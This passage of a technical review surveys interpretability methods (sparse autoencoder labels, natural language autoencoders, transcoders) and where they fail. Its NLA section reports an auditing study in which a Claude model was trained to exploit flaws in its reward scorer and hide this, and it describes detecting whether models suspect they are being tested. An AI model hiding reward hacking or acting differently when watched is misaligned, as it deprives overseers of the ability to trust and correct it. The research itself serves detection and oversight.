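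SAE latents may have more consistent meanings than neurons, but their labels still depend on the corpus. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) compared latents' simulation scores on two general collections of web text. The ten highest-scoring latents on one collection overlapped with the ten highest on the other no more than chance would predict. Drawing new random examples from the same collection had a similar effect, so much of the difference is probably noise in the scores rather than a change in what the latents respond to.

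### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Latents can have high-scoring labels even if the network has learned nothing, as the example of the randomly initialised copy of GPT-2 showed. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for latents from randomly initialised and trained networks, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

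They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three kinds of random network. The first kind had the model's parameters from before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of the same average and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input and output tokens). As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's input embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared. They labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the scorer would rate a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

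On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The scores differed more in the smallest models, where random networks scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network can have describable latents because it still processes its input consistently. The word "trainers" always enters as the same vector, and the random layers transform it in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a direction for it. Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, and a label that names the right token easily scores well.

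Some labels contain much more than that. One latent in a fully random network was most active on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The network had learned nothing, so the idea of authority can only have come from the explainer.

Heap and colleagues found that in the later layers of trained networks, SAE latents responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these latents also had high-scoring labels. Latents in the random networks showed no such development. So the trained networks did contain more abstract latents, but the average label score did not reflect this difference. A high average is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the concepts in its labels, and no evidence that it computes with them.

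Another test keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. Its most successful baseline starts with random dictionary directions and lets training move each one only a limited distance.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
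| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAE was far from random, however, because training could adjust the encoder freely and turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point). After a turn that large, 36% of the direction's squared length is perpendicular to its starting point. With the directions fixed, the same design explained only 58% of the variance, and editing scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

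A different baseline is more worrying for labels. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust the dictionary directions and the threshold at which each latent became active, but not the kind of activation each latent responded to. About 30% of the latents still had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. This resembles the result for random directions in BERT. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

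### Text the label covers but the latent misses

Labelling a latent "harmful requests" suggests that it activates on harmful requests in general. The passages that activate it can't show this, even if every one of them is a harmful request. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often such generalisations fail.

In one study, researchers gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. They didn't give it the latent's label, since a bad label could have led it to write the wrong kind of text. A latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. In a Gemma SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 had a sensitivity of at most 0.2.

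That is only about 6% of the well-labelled latents. The true failure rate may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that stopped responding when the original passages were shortened. These exclusions left about a fifth of the initial sample and may have favoured simpler latents. The failures don't seem to come from badly written passages. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

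Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is the pressure for sparsity. If a dictionary has latents for both mathematics and algebra, it can activate one fewer latent by leaving "mathematics" off whenever "algebra" is on. The mathematics latent then responds to mathematics except algebra, but a label based on its active passages would probably omit the exception. A researcher who disabled it to test whether the model needs mathematical knowledge for a task would leave the algebra latent unchanged.

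### What a latent responds to and what it does

Most labels describe the text that activates a latent. Describing an algorithm also requires knowing how the latent affects later computation, and this effect may be quite different from what the activating text suggests. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words associated with reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple description.

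In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) worked out the effects of latents from the model's parameters, without example texts. The last step of a language model multiplies an activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a latent's dictionary direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the latent would directly promote. In two Gemma models, about a quarter of latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of the word "trust".

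This figure depends heavily on the choice of cutoffs. Liu and Deng used three measures of coherence and set each cutoff at the median for one layer. At most half of that layer's latents could therefore pass all three, and only an eighth would have passed if the measures had been independent. A latent that fails may still have a meaning that doesn't correspond to a group of similar tokens.

Some latents mainly affected attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions, by changing which earlier tokens the next layer drew on. Liu and Deng checked this by setting individual latents to zero. Zeroing a latent they had predicted would direct attention typically changed the relevant attention pattern at least 43 times as much as zeroing a comparable latent. A label listing the topics that activate such a latent could be accurate and still omit its role in the computation.

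Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared the two kinds of meaning. They built an AI agent that writes separate descriptions of what activates a latent and what the latent promotes, tests both, and revises them for up to ten rounds. An input description had to identify texts that activate the latent and reject closely related texts that don't. The agent produced reliable descriptions of both kinds for 215 of 250 latents from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The two meanings differed for 70.7% of those 215.

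| Text that activates the latent | Words the latent promotes |
|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Trucks | "load", "freight", "sleeper" |
| The word "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" |
| The word "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

Liu and colleagues count the first row as equivalent and the next three as shifts from one concept to a related one, but they could not establish a connection in the last row. Shifts made up 63.7% of the 215 latents and unconnected pairs only 7%. The boundary between "equivalent" and "related" is a matter of judgement. A reader who knew only the label "trucks" would not be very surprised by "freight". The label "alone" would be much more misleading, because a reader could not guess from it that the latent promotes words of disgust.

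A latent can respond to one thing and promote another without being faulty, because a network has to turn its inputs into something else. A latent that detects tourism and promotes the names of resorts may be doing a small part of that work. But calling it "the tourism feature" describes only what activates it. Readers then have to guess its effect, and they will probably guess something plausible, which may be wrong.

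### Stricter tests

Researchers who rely on automated labels can reply that most of these problems have known remedies and that labels contain real information. Chen (2026) tested the second claim in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, after finding a serious flaw in some existing fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small. The passages that activated a latent nearly always had the activating token in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked achieved an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the labels. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the tests had marked, and under a more cautious assumption the rule's accuracy was 0.880.

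Chen then cut new passages at random positions, which removed this clue. One scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the correct labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between latents. The labels were therefore informative, though far from complete. Chen also found no evidence that the flaw had changed which latents scored best, although the test was small.

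Better sampling addresses some of the other problems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages from every quarter of the activation range and adds passages that activate a similar latent but not the one being labelled. It also has one model write the labels and another test them. The added passages would reveal the error in the "classical music" label from the cello example. Repeating the test would help too. In one set of simulation scores, van der Ben and colleagues attributed 59% of the variance to the random choice of examples and less than 7% to the design of the SAE, so a single run is weak evidence of which design is better.

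Researchers can also test labels against a feature's effects on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that combining descriptions of inputs and outputs worked best on tests of both. Paulo and colleagues found that latents with poor input labels were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects, so some apparently meaningless latents may have had the wrong kind of label. Some causal tests don't test labels, though. The fact-editing score in the random-baseline experiments comes from swapping latents selected by training, so it can be high even if nobody knows what any of them mean.

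These remedies help rule out bad labels, but they can't prove that a label is correct. As *DECODE* (2026) notes, nobody has a set of true labels to compare with, and different scores can disagree about the same label. A stricter test also needs somebody to think of the right near misses. Even a perfect label describes only its own latent. If an SAE has a latent for red squares, the label "red square" may pass every test of the latent's inputs and effects even though the model handles colour and shape separately.

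## Translating activations into sentences

An SAE divides an activation into latents, and each latent then gets a label a few words long. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns the whole activation into a few short paragraphs of English, without a dictionary of latents, which could keep some of the meaning that short labels lose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method, and Anthropic now uses it to examine its Claude models before release. English can express far more than a list of latents can, but the descriptions NLAs produce contain many false statements.

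### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

1. Researchers run the model on a passage and take the activation *h* at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. Where the vector belongs, researchers insert *h* (multiplied by a constant) in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbaliser then writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
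3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one *h* came from, reads *z* inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its last activation into the reconstruction *ĥ*.

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two activations:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Researchers report the result as an FVE, as they do for SAEs. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions missed 20% to 40% of the variance. An NLA resembles a projection because activations that differ only in the part the descriptions leave out can produce the same description, but it isn't literally one, because the verbaliser chooses its words partly at random and can describe one activation in several ways.

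Two untrained copies of the model can't do this, because neither has ever received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 a passage of text and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" when the passage ends. For a passage of Korean history that broke off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude answered that the name needed completing and that the style was that of a formal chronicle. The verbaliser learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse, which brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses, and they introduce human concepts into the method before the verbaliser has had any feedback about the activations.

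Reinforcement learning then gives the verbaliser a higher reward the closer its descriptions bring *ĥ* to *h*, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty for departing from the style of the warm start helps keep the text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. They also tested whether the finished descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

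### Evidence for the method

Some descriptions have led to predictions that researchers could check in other ways. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

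Adding anything related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, so they ran a second test that avoided this problem. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention any new number. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that it shows the model had a belief about rewards. The added vector might have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. The original behaviour was also fragile, and did not appear when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it through Anthropic's public service.

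A more convincing case involved an unexplained fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the message gave an obvious reason to. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This confirmed the source of the fault, but not every step by which those examples led the model to answer in Russian.

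The auditing results are also encouraging. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to discover the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that created the motive, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

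It's unclear how much of this came from reading activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it could have drawn on information about the supposed flaws in its own parameters. But NLAs made from the same model and trained on a later layer did not mention the general motive, which suggests that the activation mattered too. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what the model was computing at that token.

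The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's use of NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way. The descriptions could therefore be tracking a real state but mislabelling it.

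### Themes, names and details

Statements about the input text are easier to check than statements about the model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into separate claims and compare them with the text. About 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Many of the errors were close to the truth. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular record that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes rather than relying on single statements.

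The NLAs that Anthropic released for smaller open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four of them and found that the source text did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. When a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description from a similar NLA gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but a reconstructor could still use them, because two sound a little like Grizzell and all three correctly indicate that the text is giving somebody's real name.

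A good reconstruction is weak evidence that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing what it does. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the second half with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, found that descriptions could be used to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were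 good.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. It took 1,517 specific claims from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from Alibaba, and changed each to a false alternative. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that was known to be present. Separate classifiers also had trouble recovering specific facts from the activations, so many of the facts may not have been there to describe. The warm start may make this worse, because it trains the verbaliser to imitate summaries that Claude wrote with the whole passage in view. Those summaries include quotations and names, so the verbaliser learns to supply such details even when the activation doesn't contain them.

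A different test seems to give a conflicting result. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in each description at once, which lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. Yet about 90% of the specific claims were already false. The two results are compatible if names mainly convey the subject. "Bing Maps" suggests mapping software even when the text never mentions Bing, and replacing it with a payments company removes that clue. Changing one name among many would matter much less.

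### Training an NLA on false descriptions

If the score doesn't depend on truth, an NLA that starts from false descriptions might score nearly as well as a normal one. Researchers tested this in 2026 by retraining the Qwen2.5-7B NLA with Anthropic's code and changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

They first tried irrelevant remarks. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, about 12% of that stage. In another, Claude used metaphors to express a love of Carthage in its summaries. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. This makes sense because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping to tell activations apart.

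False statements were much harder to remove. The researchers asked Claude to identify the important features of a passage and then write something related but untrue. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers compared the resulting NLA with a normally trained one on 1,000 new passages. Another Claude model judged whether each claim was plausible, meaning true of the text, and could give partial credit.

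| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false version became almost as good at reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. The researchers suggest two causes, both of which could apply.

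A few true words may contain most of the information. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly. The final paragraph of a description concerns that word and matters most for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67, although the researchers did not examine that run closely.

The false claims may also follow a pattern. If the verbaliser writes about cats whenever the text is about dogs, and about horses whenever it is about cats, the reconstructor can learn to reverse the substitution, so no information is lost even though every statement is false. Dingeto found codes of this general kind in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks, where the true content of every activation was known. A separately trained reconstructor made far less use of the false wording in the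 same descriptions, so the code was specific to the original pair. The same check on the Qwen NLA could help show how much of its score depends on such a code.

The experiment used one small and fairly old model and 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Even the normal version was much less accurate than the NLA for Opus 4.6, so false starting descriptions might do less harm in a larger model. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61 against 0.70, so a higher FVE doesn't guarantee more accurate descriptions.

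### More informative and less accurate

In the normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that descriptions became more informative over the same stage. They measured this by giving the descriptions to another model and asking it questions, for example about the topic of the text. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on text classification.

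A description can become more informative and less accurate at the same time. If a passage is about a different Korean king, "The text describes King Sejong's reforms" is false, but it gives a reader a much better idea of the subject than "A historical text", which is true but vague. Lek and colleagues found both changes in the same training runs on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became better at separating closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", but they also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count claims. Neither group found the fall in false claims that one might expect if better reconstruction made descriptions more accurate.

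Longer training can also make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that every ability they tested improved during the first 100 steps. After that, descriptions became less likely to mention plausible methods for solving mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training replaces information of little use for reconstruction with information that helps it more.

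### Changing the reward

One remedy is to reward true statements. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* added a reward term for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the source text. Over 800 further steps, that share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. The result comes from one model. The term also checks only for matching strings, so a false sentence could still score well if it contained the right name.

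Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to judge the descriptions. When it did so throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. One began "Academic event or presentation announcement", whereas the ordinary NLA had wrongly named particular universities. Using the judge for only the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate without making them much vaguer, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

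Lek and colleagues changed what counts as a good reconstruction. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "it points east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But a reconstructor that must give a single answer does no better on average with that description, because east and west cancel out, so the description gets no credit. Their version, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description and gives the description credit for narrowing that range. Most claims were still unsupported, but the share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen and from 78% to 61% for Gemma, with similar usefulness overall.

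Other proposals change more than the reward. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstructed text, which a reader can also inspect. Dingeto found that rewarding the verbaliser for claims the reconstruction depends on did not help, and instead trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. This training worked almost perfectly in the artificial tasks but only partly in a small language model, and it changes the network it is meant to help explain.

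Rewards based on facts in the source text train the verbaliser to describe the text correctly, but a description could match all of those facts and still be wrong about what the model does with the text.

### What the input text already contains

Translating activations into words is of little use if the result only describes the input text, which the reader can already see. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older ways of doing this translation. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, a model given only the input text did at least as well on average as the same model given activations.

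In another experiment, a model was trained on invented people and learned their invented attributes, but the verbalisers could not recover any of these facts from its activations. In the reverse experiment, a verbaliser that had learned the facts produced some of them from the activations of a model that had not, apparently by recognising the names and answering from its own knowledge. These experiments did not include NLAs, but an NLA's verbaliser is also a full language model and could make the same mistake.

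Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. A researcher can ask an oracle whether a model has identified the user's language, instead of hoping that a description will mention it. But the oracle can use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. They therefore give more weight to an NLA that mentions Russian without being asked.

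Bazzani and Mossing provide evidence that NLAs can extract information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use when asked for it directly. They asked Qwen3-8B, another small Alibaba model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable model could get the information without NLAs.

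Predicting what a model will do is a harder test, and closer to the purpose of a mechanistic explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and measured how changes to the prompt affected them. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30. An AI agent then had to predict which changes would matter. Its predictions were no better with NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs than with the transcript alone, and the result was the same with agents from three companies.

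The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both what the researchers changed and the behaviour. But they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The agent had to infer the causal link from the two ideas appearing near each other, and a person trying to work out the model's algorithm from the same text would have to do the same.

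## Replacing a layer with an interpretable stand-in

SAEs and NLAs describe what an activation contains, but researchers still have to infer how the network computes one activation from the previous one. A transcoder models that computation directly. It is a sparse network trained to predict the output of one part of the model from that part's input. Researchers can then study the transcoder's steps in place of the model's own, but the transcoder may reach the same output by different steps.

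### From contents to computation

Each layer of a language model combines attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to get the values of its neurons, and combines those values with a second matrix. Transcoders usually stand in for MLPs. If *x* is the MLP's input and *y* its output, a transcoder computes

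latents: *z* = σ(*W*ᵢₙ*x* + *b*ᵢₙ)

prediction: *ŷ* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*z* + *b*ₒᵤₜ

and training minimises ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² plus a sparsity penalty on *z*. An SAE would receive *y* and rebuild it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

The main advantage of transcoders is that they make causes easier to trace. To find out how an SAE latent before an MLP affects one after it, a researcher has to follow the effect through thousands of neurons, whose responses depend on everything else in the input. With transcoders, one latent affects another through a fixed weight, at least within a single token position.

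Olah writes that he underappreciated how radical this change was. He treats an SAE's latents as a way of describing activations, and thinks a poor choice of latents makes the computation hard to understand but doesn't mislead anyone. The red circle missing from an SAE's dictionary suggests that this view is slightly too favourable to SAEs. A transcoder's latents amount to a claim about how the layer works, which can be false even if every latent has a clear meaning and the transcoder predicts the layer's output accurately.

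Modelling the computation does seem to help find a model's own units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active at a time, so its output was always a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder with the same dictionary size and sparsity on the middle layer, and matched each neuron's output vector to the most similar direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 for the SAE and 0.71 for the transcoder.

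The transcoder did clearly better, but 0.71 is far from an exact match. It had the right number of latents and the right number active, and its normalised prediction error was only 0.01. Part of the gap may come from rarely active neurons, which count as much as frequently active ones in the average but barely affect the prediction error. Even so, nearly perfect predictions didn't guarantee that the transcoder had found the right units.

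### A stand-in that memorises

Olah shows how this can happen with a layer that turns each number in its input into its absolute value. It needs two neurons for each coordinate:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so if *x*ᵢ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. The coordinates never interact. In Olah's data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data recovered these neurons almost exactly.

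He then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, in 5% of the data. The layer still treats *p* like any other input, so a faithful transcoder needs three active latents for it, one for each nonzero coordinate. But a single latent that activates on *p* and outputs *p* would also give the right answer, and the sparsity penalty favours using one latent over using three. The transcoder learned such a latent. Its contribution to the output was

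*p* · ReLU(*c*(*p*·*x*) − *b*)

where *c* and *b* are learned numbers. The latents for the three separate coordinates also changed, so that they no longer activated on *p*.

A transcoder memorises an input only if some input recurs in its training data and the training penalises active latents. When Olah varied both, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. Ordinary text probably meets the first condition, since licences and famous quotations recur word for word. The second is usually met because the penalty produces the sparsity that makes transcoders readable.

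An example with hand-chosen weights shows how such a stand-in misleads on new inputs. The example ignores negative numbers and every coordinate after the third. The memorising latent is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), and it adds its value to all three outputs. The latent for the first coordinate is ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃), and it adds its value to the first output only. The latents for the other two coordinates are defined in the same way.

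| Input | Layer's output | Stand-in's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

The stand-in matches the layer exactly on *p* and on every input with only one nonzero coordinate. A researcher who tested only those inputs would naturally conclude that the layer recognises *p* as a special case, and would then make a wrong prediction for (1, 1, 0). A real transcoder would do better on any combination common in its training data.

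In this example, the sparsity penalty selects the wrong algorithm before any human preference for sensible stories has an effect. Real models do memorise some inputs, so a memorising latent is sometimes correct. A researcher cannot tell whether a given one is correct from its label or from the prediction error.

### Matching the layer's responses

A small change to the input can distinguish the two mechanisms. If *x*₁ rises from 1 to 1.01 while the rest of *p* stays the same, the layer outputs (1.01, 1, 1), but the hand-made stand-in outputs (1.01, 1.01, 1.01). The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which output *i* changes with input *j*. At *p*, the layer's Jacobian for the first three coordinates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the stand-in's consists entirely of ones.

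Olah therefore adds a penalty for the difference between the two, which he calls Jacobian matching:

‖*J*_MLP − *J*_transcoder‖²_F

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, here 6. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a huge amount of compute in a real model, so Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector *v* and penalises ‖*J*_MLP *v* − *J*_transcoder *v*‖², which on average gives the same penalty up to a constant. In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly inaccurate.

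Comparing Jacobians works because the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum of contributions from the active neurons, and each contribution depends only on that neuron's input and output weights. Comparing them over many inputs is therefore close to comparing mechanisms, and it ignores irrelevant differences such as the order of the neurons.

However, training can produce latents that get around the penalty. For example, the latent ReLU(100*x* − 99.99) has a value of only 0.01 at *x* = 1, but a slope of 100. Such latents can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the output or to a sparsity penalty based on the size of the latents. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active latents penalizes them more.

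An exact match to the layer's Jacobian may not be desirable either. Networks seem to use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. If a feature uses ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that are by-products of the sharing. A good transcoder should reproduce the large component and ignore the rest. Nobody knows how much of a real Jacobian is by-product, so it is unclear what score a faithful transcoder should get. Olah asks readers to treat all of this as preliminary.

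### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of a language model at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

*ŷ*_ℓ = sum over all layers *k* ≤ ℓ of *W*_(*k*→ℓ) *z*_*k*

where *z*_*k* contains the latents that read from layer *k*. Together with the original attention parts, this makes a replacement model. Its errors build up, because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it.

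Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed, and at each layer they add back whatever the transcoder missed as an uninterpreted error term. The replacement model's outputs then match the original model's exactly.

The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of an edge is the source's value times a weight, so a latent with a value of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to its target. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph led from latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through latents that promote their first letters, to the answer. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers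 prune weak nodes and group similar latents by hand under a shared label. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Šekrst and Geld point out that such a graph primarily explains the replacement model. They compare this model to a model organism in biology, which may or may not resemble the species researchers care about.

### Skipping a step

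Olah notes that each transcoder has to predict the model's actual state after a single nonlinear step, which limits how different the substitute can be. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same program. An ordinary transcoder can therefore differ from the model's procedure only within a single layer, as it did in the absolute-value example.

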